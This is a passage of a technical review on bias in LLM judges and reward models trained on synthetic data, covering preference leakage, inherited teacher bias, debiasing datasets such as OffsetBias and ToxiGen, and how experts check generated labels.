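The study is a limited guide to evaluators. Every model trained on its own output, so the results don't show whether bias passes from one model to another. Generated text replaced real text, and no condition used generated text known to be unbiased, so some of the harm may come from generated text in general rather than from its bias. The profession task is at least classification with labels fixed in advance, as in many synthetic datasets for evaluators. Detecting misogyny is closer to an evaluator's work, but the models tested on it had trained on survey questions, not on labelled comments.

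*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examined models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. On harmless prompts, their stereotyping rate was 10.50%, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, while toxicity rose only from 17.72% to 20.28%. These models weren't evaluators either, and learning to reason may account for some of the change.

### When a judge grades a model trained on its own data

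If a company trains a chatbot on answers written by GPT-4o and then uses GPT-4o to grade it, the grades may be too high, because the chatbot has learned habits that GPT-4o favours. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Each set of answers was used to train a separate copy of a smaller "student" model. The students then answered questions from the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged which student's answer was better.

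The preference leakage score is calculated from two students and the two large models that taught them. Each student's inflation is the win rate its own teacher gives it minus the average of the win rates both teachers give it, as a percentage of that average. The score is the mean of the two students' inflations.

For example, suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers 60% of the time, while Gemini prefers those same answers 40% of the time. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above the average. If there are no ties, the inflation for Gemini's student is the same, so the score is also 20%.

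| Generators, also acting as judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2.5 14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2.5 14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral 7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
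| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

For two equally good students, the highest average, 27.9%, would mean that each wins about 64% of the time when its own teacher judges and 36% when the other's teacher does. A gap of that size could easily reverse a ranking.

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama are harder to interpret. The measure detects only differences between two judges, so if both favoured the GPT-4o student equally, it would show no leakage. A high score is also ambiguous, because one of the judges might be right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a design that addresses part of this problem by adding a control judge from neither student's family.

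Comparisons with human judgments give firmer evidence. Li, Sun and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs of answers in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4 through its training data, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They counted how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other, and how often it made the opposite mistake. The first error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher than the second.

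Further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini students showed more leakage when the generator and judge were more closely related. The leakage score was 23.6% when the same model generated the data and judged the results. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data from GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with older related models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Leakage also increased with the share of training data that came from the related generator, and Li, Sun and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

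Most of the effect seems to come from the text the large models write, not the labels they assign. When they wrote the answers that the students learned to imitate, the score was 23.6%. When they only labelled which of two answers was better, it was 5.2%, although the training method was also different. Style plays a large part. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges were roughly at chance when asked to identify their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text would be a poor way to detect the problem.

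In all these experiments, the biased judge was an off-the-shelf model, and the model being graded was the one trained on synthetic data. The flattery evaluator, by contrast, is a judge trained on synthetic data. Li, Sun and colleagues tested inheritance only from judge to generator. They trained a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers, trained a second Mistral model on the first one's answers, and had GPT-4o judge the second. They also ran a parallel chain for Gemini. The score was 19.3% when the second model trained on the same prompts as the first, and 22.3% with different prompts, so GPT-4o's influence survived an extra generation of training. The experiment did not test whether a judge trained on GPT-4o's output would favour GPT-4o.

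### Does a judge inherit the biases of the model that trained it?

Distillation is training a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states as fact that a judge distilled from one teacher inherits its preferences for long answers, answers in a certain position and the teacher's own writing. This is plausible in theory, since more data doesn't remove a bias in the labels. But as *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains, a student can outperform one trained on the original data, because the teacher's predictions smooth out noise in the original labels.

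Direct tests on evaluators are scarce. The closest is by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained copies of Mistral 7B as judges on the same few thousand pairs of answers, changing only the model that supplied the verdicts and explanations. Then they tested the judges on pairs from the OffsetBias benchmark. In these pairs, another model wrote the better answer and GPT-4 wrote the worse one, under instructions designed to make it misleading, off-topic or incomplete. A judge that favours GPT-4's writing should therefore score badly.

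| Teacher | Correct on OffsetBias | Correct on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Mistral 7B before training) | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% |

The judge trained by GPT-4 was the worst at rejecting GPT-4's bad answers, but it did about as well as the others on MT-Bench, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The gap also appeared with a second training set, where the GPT-4-trained judge scored 25.3% and the GPT-3.5-trained one 31.4%.

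The explanations in the training data seem to matter as well as the verdicts. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict. On the first training set, this reduced the gap between the two judges from 8.7 points to 5.0, and they conclude that verdicts and explanations both contribute. But on the second, the gap grew slightly, from 6.1 points to 7.3, so how much each contributes is uncertain. In the examples they examined, GPT-4 praised depth and citations in its explanations, and the trained judge rewarded vivid, knowledgeable answers that were off-topic.

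Liu and colleagues call this an inherited preference for the teacher's answers. Their results show that the choice of teacher matters, but they don't quite establish that the student inherits the teacher's preference. Even untrained Mistral scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the test partly measures how easily a fluent wrong answer fools a small model. The tables also give no score for GPT-4. If GPT-4 easily rejects its own bad answers, the student's weakness can't simply be copied from the teacher.

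*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may be so. It tested judges on LLMBar, which includes four sets of answer pairs where the wrong answer looks more polished than the right one. GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77% of cases, depending on the set. JudgeLM and Prometheus, two judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts, did so in only 17% to 47%, showing a strong bias towards polish that GPT-4 mostly lacked. The GPT-4 version tested was slightly newer than the one used to train them, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

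Huang, Qu and colleagues suspect that this bias arises because a model trained to produce fluent text may also prefer fluent text. They also trained a judge from DeBERTa, a small model built to read text rather than generate it. It beat JudgeLM and Prometheus on all four sets but scored only 27% to 55%.

The evidence for inherited position bias is thinner still. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained their judge on GPT-4's verdicts for 100,000 questions and found that it tended to prefer whichever answer came first. They note that GPT-4 has position bias too, but that doesn't prove the judge inherited it. In the same paper's results, PandaLM, a judge trained on GPT-3.5's labels, was more consistent than GPT-3.5 itself. It gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places in 74.8% of cases, compared with 68.9% for GPT-3.5. Some of the inconsistency is random, so these figures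 don't isolate position bias, but they give no sign that PandaLM was more biased than GPT-3.5.

A similar test for length bias seems to be missing. How much bias there is to inherit would depend on the teacher:

- *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with extra text and measured judges' preferences for the longer version. Gemini and Llama models favoured padding, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude leaned slightly against it, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was almost neutral, at −0.04.
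- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the largest value was 0.010. Its measure was different, and the paper warns against applying the result to other tasks.

A judge can also pick up a preference for long answers from human labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people tend to prefer longer answers too.

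Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models gave higher or lower scores to answers that were more typical of one language model than of others. The correlations between typicality and reward were weak, averaging about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They suggest that the reward models may have picked up the language models' styles from synthetic preference data, but they didn't test this by training reward models with and without such data.

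Distillation can even remove a teacher's quirks. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trained a ranking model on one LLM judge's labels and then distilled it into a simpler one. A second, independent judge rated the simpler model's rankings at 0.771 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.577 for its teacher. The paper's hypothesis is that the simpler model lacked the capacity to learn the first judge's peculiarities. If so, inheritance may depend partly on how hard a bias is to learn, and a preference for long answers is presumably easy to learn.

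### Bias from the base model

An evaluator usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and it can inherit biases from that training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more credit to words about individual achievement and freedom.

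Christian and colleagues tested whether the preference data was responsible by training their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models with identical data and settings. The two still differed, and the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Switching preference datasets had little effect, but using more data helped. Largely overcoming the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even that wasn't enough for reward models built on Qwen. The flattery company's 10,000 examples might therefore leave much of the base model's bias in place, even if every label were correct.

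Inherited bias is harder to identify if the company fine-tunes a Llama model on data that another Llama model generated, because a bias in the finished evaluator could come from the data, the base model or both. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same base model with different teachers.

Fein and colleagues' results show how much the base model might matter for flattery in particular. Three of their reward models, all Skywork models, shared a training process but had different base models. They gave these models questions the models could answer correctly, but added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward model built on Qwen with 8 billion parameters sided with the user's mistake in 24% of cases, compared with 31% for the one built on Llama at the same size and 43% for the one built on Qwen with 0.6 billion parameters.

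## Does synthetic data built to remove a bias remove it?

A company that knows its evaluator favours flattery can generate examples that contradict the bias, such as pairs in which a blunt, correct answer is labelled better than a warm, wrong one. Developers have tried this against several biases, including a preference for long answers and a tendency to flag harmless mentions of minorities as abuse. The data has reduced some biases, left others in place and made a few worse. In the best-known attempts, people checked the examples used for testing but few or none of the training labels.

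### OffsetBias: wrong answers with better style

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) first looked for biases to remove by running six models as judges on existing benchmarks and looking for patterns in the wrong verdicts. They kept a suspected bias only if further examples of it misled most of the models. Six biases met this criterion, and the researchers built EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 test pairs, to measure them. Every author had to agree that one answer in each pair was objectively right.

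They made the training pairs differently. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but the results weren't difficult enough. Asking for particular errors worked better, because GPT-4's usual polish then made the wrong answers attractive without further instructions. They used two methods:

- **Off-topic answers.** This resembles the altered-question method of Self-Taught Evaluators, except that the two answers come from different sources. GPT-4 writes and answers the altered question, while the better answer comes from the weaker GPT-3.5 or from an existing dataset, so the wrong answer usually has the better style.
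- **Erroneous answers.** GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answers the original question but includes a false fact, leaves out something necessary, adds something irrelevant, stops short or departs from the instruction. The better answer comes from an existing dataset.

GPT-4 also checked that the altered question differed from the original and that the erroneous answers were really wrong. Park and colleagues then discarded pairs as too easy if both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on existing data chose the right answer. The filters removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

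The filter that removes easy pairs probably raised the share of wrong labels. A competent judge disagrees with a wrong label, which makes the pair look hard, so the filter keeps it. If 50 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and the filter removes 60% of the correctly labelled pairs but none of the mislabelled ones, 380 correctly labelled pairs and 50 mislabelled ones remain. The error rate rises from 5% to about 12%. Human review would be especially useful after such a filter, but Park and colleagues describe only checks by models.

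To test the data, they trained two judges from Llama 3 8B, one on 268,000 existing preference examples and the other on the same examples plus OffsetBias. They also added OffsetBias to an existing reward model. The table shows each evaluator's accuracy on EvalBiasBench, in per cent.

| Bias | The wrong answer... | Judge without OffsetBias | Judge with it | Reward model without it | Reward model with it |
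|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | is longer | 76.5 | 85.3 | 41.2 | 82.4 |
| Concreteness | has more figures, citations or technical terms | 92.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| Empty reference | makes up material the user forgot to include | 34.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Content continuation | continues the user's text instead of following the instruction | 83.3 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Nested instruction | answers a question inside the user's text | 29.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
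| Familiar knowledge | repeats something well known that doesn't fit the request | 75.0 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 58.3 |
| All | | 66.3 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 77.5 |

The judge improved on every bias, although most of the improvement on length came from the existing data. Llama scored 23.5% on length before any training as a judge, and the existing data alone raised that to 76.5%. On empty references, the existing data lowered the score from 61.5% to 34.6%, and OffsetBias then raised it above its original level.

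The reward model got worse on three of the six biases. The samples are small (on familiar knowledge, for example, it fell from 11 correct pairs out of 12 to 7), but the same data doesn't affect every evaluator the same way.

On the four misleading parts of LLMBar, the judge's average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 76.3%, close to GPT-4o's 79.0%. The largest gain was 18 points, on the part built with the same off-topic method, while the gain on another was only 1 point. Leaving the off-topic pairs out of the training data lowered overall accuracy on LLMBar from 81.4% to 67.2%, but barely affected agreement with people on MT-Bench. The judge therefore seems to have learned from the off-topic pairs to spot one kind of trick. The erroneous answers helped more widely, since leaving them out lowered scores by 3 to 5 points on all three benchmarks.

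A judge trained on OffsetBias could also do well on the training data by learning to reject GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote 88% of the wrong answers, while the right ones came from a mixture of other sources. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement. They also warn that a collection of counter-examples introduces "a bias in the opposite direction", and recommend mixing it with other data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on OffsetBias alone averaged 57.9 across seven tests, while one trained on all the datasets in the comparison averaged 68.9.

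Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) mixed OffsetBias with other data in *Skywork-Reward*. OffsetBias supplied a tenth of their collection of about 82,000 preference pairs. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on the collection, was among the best of its time.

Style still biased the Skywork model's choices. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o produce most of the right and wrong answers to each question and rewrite each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. In "normal" pairs, both answers have the same style. In "hard" pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a later paper on debiasing reward models, explains that a model that relies on length or formatting will do badly on the hard pairs, while one that relies on content will do well on all of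 them. People checked the facts in the chat answers, and automatic tests checked the code and maths. The Skywork model chose correctly in 70.1% of all pairs but only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

### Rewriting an answer twice

OffsetBias pairs differ in many ways at once, so they can't show which feature an evaluator responds to. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used counterfactual pairs to study five features separately: length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness.

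Because a model asked to add jargon to an answer may also change its tone or fix a clumsy sentence, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a double rewrite:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by replacing "blood pressure" with a more technical phrase.
3. It rewrites the new version to remove the feature again.
4. The evaluator compares the versions from steps 2 and 3, and the original answer plays no part.

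Both versions are now GPT-4o rewrites, so most of the model's incidental changes should appear in both. The method works only as well as GPT-4o follows the instructions. A rewrite that adds jargon could also add a mistake, and the next rewrite might not remove it.

They measured an evaluator's preferences in two ways. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which its choice differs from that of most people. An evaluator can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if the evaluator and most people each prefer the version with more jargon in 50 of 100 pairs, their skews are equal. But if the evaluator prefers it in the 50 pairs where most people prefer the other version, they disagree on every pair and miscalibration is 100%.

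People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. Judging the vagueness pairs required knowledge of language technology, so three of the authors did it.

The human verdicts are an unreliable standard for two of the features, length and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, leaving out pairs with no clear winner. Three people choosing at random would score about 71% to 75%, depending on how often they called a tie. The crowdworkers scored 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. They may have had a general preference, such as for shorter answers, but they didn't agree much on which pairs it applied to.

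The evaluators included four reward models trained on a later version of the Skywork collection. These preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The gap was much smaller for sycophancy, where the reward models chose agreeable answers slightly less often than people did. Three commercial LLM judges, however, preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A company that used such a judge to label flattery would start from a strongly biased source.

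To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for pairs in the Skywork collection where neither answer had a given feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and the new pair kept the original label. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. They describe no human check of these pairs. Keeping the original labels assumes that they were right and that adding the feature didn't make the worse answer better.

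Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The models' scores on RewardBench barely changed, so the correction didn't noticeably reduce their general accuracy. But the averages hide large differences between the features:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
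|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved, and they account for the whole improvement in the average. Skew alone is misleading. On length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, which brought their skew closer to people's, but there is little sign that they improved at identifying when the longer answer was better. The crowdworkers agreed so little with each other that the test might have missed a real improvement.

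The vagueness result also needs caution, because the judges were among the study's authors and knew what it was about. GPT-4o made both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same instructions to add each feature, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague or technical. A test on vague answers written by people or other models would show how far the improvement extends.

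OffsetBias, which targeted length bias among others, was part of the collection used to train all four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. Before their correction, the models still preferred longer answers almost twice as often as people did, which suggests that OffsetBias had not removed the bias. The preference might have been even stronger without OffsetBias, which made up only about a tenth of the collection, but nobody compared these models with versions trained without it.

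### Overcorrection

In all the new pairs in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, only the rejected answer had the feature, so a reward model could fit the pairs by treating any list, or any sign of agreement, as a fault. This causes overcorrection, where training pushes the model's preference past the point where it matches people's.

Structure is the clearest case. Before the correction, the reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of the test pairs, and people preferred it about as often, so there was no excess preference to remove. Training the models to dislike structure could only move them away from people's preferences. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although a rise that small could be due to chance.

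The original training data also favoured structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection and found that when only one answer was structured, it was preferred in 65.5% of cases. If these preferences reflect what people want, an evaluator that always prefers structure would be wrong in about 35 of 100 such pairs. Labelling every structured answer as worse would replace that error with a larger one, because an evaluator that always rejects structure would be wrong in about 65.

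Most of the labels behind the 65.5%, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as a human preference, came from machines. According to the breakdown by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, another reward model labelled about 73% of the original collection, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and humans labelled only 17%. Part of the apparent preference for structure may therefore be a bias inherited from the labelling model. People did judge the test pairs, so those verdicts are better evidence that people like structured answers.

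A developer can guard against overcorrection by including examples where the feature is welcome, such as a bulleted answer being preferred when a user asks for a list of tools. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar for structure and jargon, adding 250 ordinary chatbot examples in which the feature was about as common as in the original data. This evidently didn't prevent the rise for structure. Checking human preferences first would have helped more, because it would have shown that structure needed no correction.

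The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, also within the range of chance, because the reward models already favored agreeable answers less than people did and the new data widened the gap. But people's preferences may be the wrong target here. Crowdworkers can enjoy flattery too, and a company that wants to detect it may want an evaluator that is less swayed by it than they are. The evaluator should then be compared with the experts' labels on real answers, including answers whose praise is deserved. If the company's training data penalized every compliment, the evaluator would flag "You've clearly thought this through, though by your figures it will take nine months", which the experts would pass.

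### ToxiGen: harmless statements about minorities

The 274,000 statements by GPT-3 mentioned earlier come from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), an older and much larger attempt to remove a bias from classifiers. Toxicity detectors often flag harmless sentences that mention a minority, because in their training data such mentions mostly occur in abuse. In one human-written dataset, for example, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. To break this link, *ToxiGen* includes about as many harmless statements as toxic ones for each of 13 groups. Almost none of the statements, even the toxic ones, contain swearwords or slurs, so a detector can't succeed by looking for those either.

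For each group, the researchers collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences and a similar set of toxic ones. They showed GPT-3 five sentences at a time from one set, and it added another. They gave the new sentence that set's label, regardless of what it meant. For about 14,000 statements they also used ALICE, which steers GPT-3 towards sentences that an existing detector gets wrong.

Human annotators rated 792 statements for the test set, with three people rating each one. For 90.5% of the statements, a majority of the raters thought a human had written the text. The paper's summary also reports that annotators considered 94.5% of toxic examples to be hate speech. That figure covers only statements that annotators had already rated toxic, so it doesn't measure how often the assigned labels were right.

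A much larger check, in the paper's appendix, does measure this. Annotators rated 8,960 statements from the training data:

| How GPT-3 wrote the statement | Labelled toxic and rated toxic | Labelled harmless and rated harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 57.9% | 90.0% |
| With ALICE | 66.9% | 93.2% |

Ordinary generation produced 95% of the dataset. If the sample is representative, roughly 57,000 of the 137,000 statements labelled toxic were harmless or ambiguous, while about 14,000 of those labelled harmless were toxic or ambiguous. Labelling acceptable statements about minorities as toxic, the bias the dataset was meant to remove, was therefore about four times as common as the opposite error.

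Training on these labels nevertheless helped. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained two existing detectors further on the data and tested them on three sets of human-written text. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one; guessing would give 0.5. One detector, HateBERT, improved from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66. The other gained 0.05 to 0.09. On ToxiGen's own test set, the two detectors' scores rose from 0.57 to 0.96 and 0.93, so the training helped far more with GPT-3's statements than with human-written ones.

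These results show that the detectors got better at ranking texts, but not that they stopped flagging harmless mentions of minorities. AUC doesn't depend on where a detector sets its cutoff between toxic and harmless, so a detector can rank texts better and still flag too many harmless ones. Checking for this would have required counting false alarms on harmless statements about each group.

Later researchers have not trusted ToxiGen's original labels. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, merged ToxiGen with four other datasets and relabelled the combined data. They call ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" and blame the assumption that a toxic prompt produces a toxic statement. Hartvigsen and colleagues themselves released a second set of labels for the whole dataset, produced by a classifier trained on the 8,960 human-rated statements.

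Human ratings can also be wrong. In one training example, the writer thanks MGTOW for its support. Annotators rated this harmless, probably because they didn't know that MGTOW is a misogynistic online movement.

Ratings can also depend on whether the annotator belongs to the group a statement is about. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 2,520 ToxiGen statements about eight groups, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. They did the same for versions in which GPT-4o had placed the statement in an imaginary conversation. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often, especially those about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. For statements about Asian people, outsiders instead more often missed harm that members saw.

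If outsiders correct ToxiGen, some of its bias could therefore remain, because they tend to make the same kind of error found in the original labels. Suvarna and colleagues use the members' ratings as the gold labels. A classifier they trained on those ratings was 5.5% more accurate on their test set than the best existing system they tried.

### Newer hate-speech data

A simple improvement on ToxiGen's method is to read each statement before labelling it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with models in *PersonaHate*. They wrote 2,285 short descriptions of imaginary speakers, or personas, drawing some from posts on a notoriously hateful message board and the rest from a general collection. Eight language models then wrote what each persona might say about 34 groups, once with positive views and once with negative ones. This produced 791,283 usable texts. Six models judged each text,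 and it was labelled hateful if at least four judged it so.

Only 13.9% of the texts qualified, although half of the prompts had asked for negative views. Labelling each text by its prompt, as ToxiGen did, would have produced many false positives. The share that qualified ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 18.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 3 Haiku usually refused, so it produced usable text for only 12.3% of the prompts.

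Three people then rated 400 of the texts. The models' labels matched the majority rating in 87.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.73. The three people were unanimous on 281 texts, and the labels matched their rating on 98.2% of those. The overall figures imply that the labels matched the majority on only 72 of the 119 texts where people disagreed, or 61%, which is not much better than chance.

Voting among models reduces a bias only if the models don't share it. Kath and colleagues report research in which some older models consistently missed abuse, while chatbots trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, consistently flagged too much. Zhang and colleagues used human-labelled social media posts to choose their threshold of four votes. With that threshold, the panel caught 91.8% of the hateful posts, but about a quarter of the posts it flagged weren't hateful according to the human labels.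 It made nearly four false alarms for every hateful post it missed. The panel's errors on real posts were therefore mostly in the same direction as ToxiGen's, although agreement on the generated texts was better.

The data was useful for training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a balanced selection of 67,452 texts and tested them on four benchmarks, three written by people and one by language models. Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to detect hate speech, gained 7 to 8 F1 points on each human-written benchmark. Four existing detectors gained about 8 points on the machine-written benchmark but only half a point on average on the human-written ones. Each got worse on at least one human-written benchmark, and one fell from 90.8 to 84.6 on a set of tweets. So the synthetic data can largely replace missing training data, but it adds little for a detector already trained on real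 posts.

FARE used twelve generators without testing how much the variety mattered. In *PersonaHate*, using eight generators instead of one raised average F1 by 3.9 points, with the number of training examples fixed at 10,000. Using more generators makes the evaluator less dependent on the peculiarities of any one of them, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Other tests of synthetic hate speech have had mixed results:

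- *ToxiGAN* (2026) used a language model to guide a smaller generator and improved classifiers on four datasets, on average by more than the other methods it tried. The gains were largest for detecting hateful text.
- *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) had two annotators review 1,120 generated texts. One of the two set-ups they singled out produced the best classifier among those using the T5 model as generator, yet the annotators considered none of its texts realistic.
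- Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic text politely. Models that learned from synthetic toxic text did up to 30% worse than those that learned from human text, because the generators kept repeating a small set of insults. These models weren't evaluators, but a classifier trained on the same text would see the same narrow range of insults.

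None of these results directly measures whether an evaluator treats groups equally. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a better test, which takes a sentence with a known label and changes only the group it mentions. The correct verdict stays the same, so if the evaluator's verdict changes, the group's name has caused an error. Across four off-the-shelf language models, swapping the group changed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of hateful sentence templates. The worst model, Hy4, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. Running the same test on harmless sentences, before and after training a detector on ToxiGen or PersonaHate, would show whether the data removes the bias it was built to remove.

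## How do experts check a generated example, and does the machine's label sway them?

ToxiGen measured how unreliable its labels were by having people rate a sample of the statements. The flattery company could have its experts check the generated answers before it trains on them. They might see "Three months is ambitious but achievable", the failed rewrite of the café answer, which the dataset labels honest. An expert should change the label to flattery, but one who sees "honest" beside the answer might leave it unchanged.

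The company can ask its experts to accept or reject each example as a whole, to label the text without seeing the existing label, or to approve or correct the existing label after seeing it. It can also have them label a few hundred answers and use those to test a model that checks the rest.

### Reading every example

Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe the most thorough approach in *FairI Tales*. They used it to build INDIC-BIAS, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots are biased for or against 85 Indian castes, religions, regional groups and tribes. The benchmark doesn't train an evaluator, but they expanded it from seeds in much the same way. Five annotators, including the authors, wrote 50 seed scenarios for each task. A typical scenario describes a man caught picking a tourist's pocket and leaves a blank for his identity. GPT-4o then wrote thousands more, and trained annotators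 read every one and kept only those that were suitable.

| Topic | What the tested chatbot must do | Generated | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Say which of two identities makes the scenario more plausible | 2,500 | 2,280 | 8.8% |
| Bias | Say who deserves the credit or blame | 1,200 | 1,128 | 6.0% |
| Bias | Give a person advice | 1,600 | 1,150 | 28.1% |
| Stereotypes | Say which of two identities makes the scenario more plausible | 10,000 | 8,580 | 14.2% |
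| Stereotypes | Say who is responsible | 5,700 | 5,285 | 7.3% |

(The paper prints 5.5% for the second row, but its own counts give 6.0%.)

Many of the faults were in the scenarios' text, so correcting the labels could not have fixed them. Some scenarios had no blank for the identity, some were too vague, and one revealed the stereotype it was supposed to test for. Writing the seeds by hand also showed the annotators which mistakes were common, and they used this to improve GPT-4o's instructions.

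A rejection rate doesn't show how many bad examples the reviewers missed, and Nawale and colleagues acknowledge that some may remain. The project's most qualified people, five sociologists, vetted the topics, while trained annotators reviewed the scenarios. The flattery company could divide the work similarly, with experts deciding which kinds of flattery the data should cover and trained staff rejecting plainly broken answers. The staff would probably miss the subtle cases, though.

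### Showing the label or hiding it

Approving a label seems to take less work than choosing one. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a paper on using LLMs to label emotions in text, had two annotators review 40 passages along with the model's labels. The annotators agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried hiding the model's labels, but went back to showing them for another 160 passages.

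The annotators had no definitions of the emotions and were told to judge intuitively. Without a definition, it is hard to call a plausible label wrong, so some of that agreement may have come from seeing the labels on the screen.

In blind relabelling, the expert sees only the text and chooses a label, which the company then compares with the existing one. Any agreement is therefore independent evidence for the label. A domain expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments this way for Hakimi and colleagues. Blind labels don't show whether the text itself is any good, so the expert also needs a way to mark an example as unusable.

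### Using a model as the checker

For a large dataset, a model can do most of the checking if people first check the model. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this with data for training small classifiers to detect ambition, envy, investigation and democracy in an LLM's internal activity. GPT-4o took sentences from old books and wrote pairs of new ones with a similar structure, one with the concept and one without.

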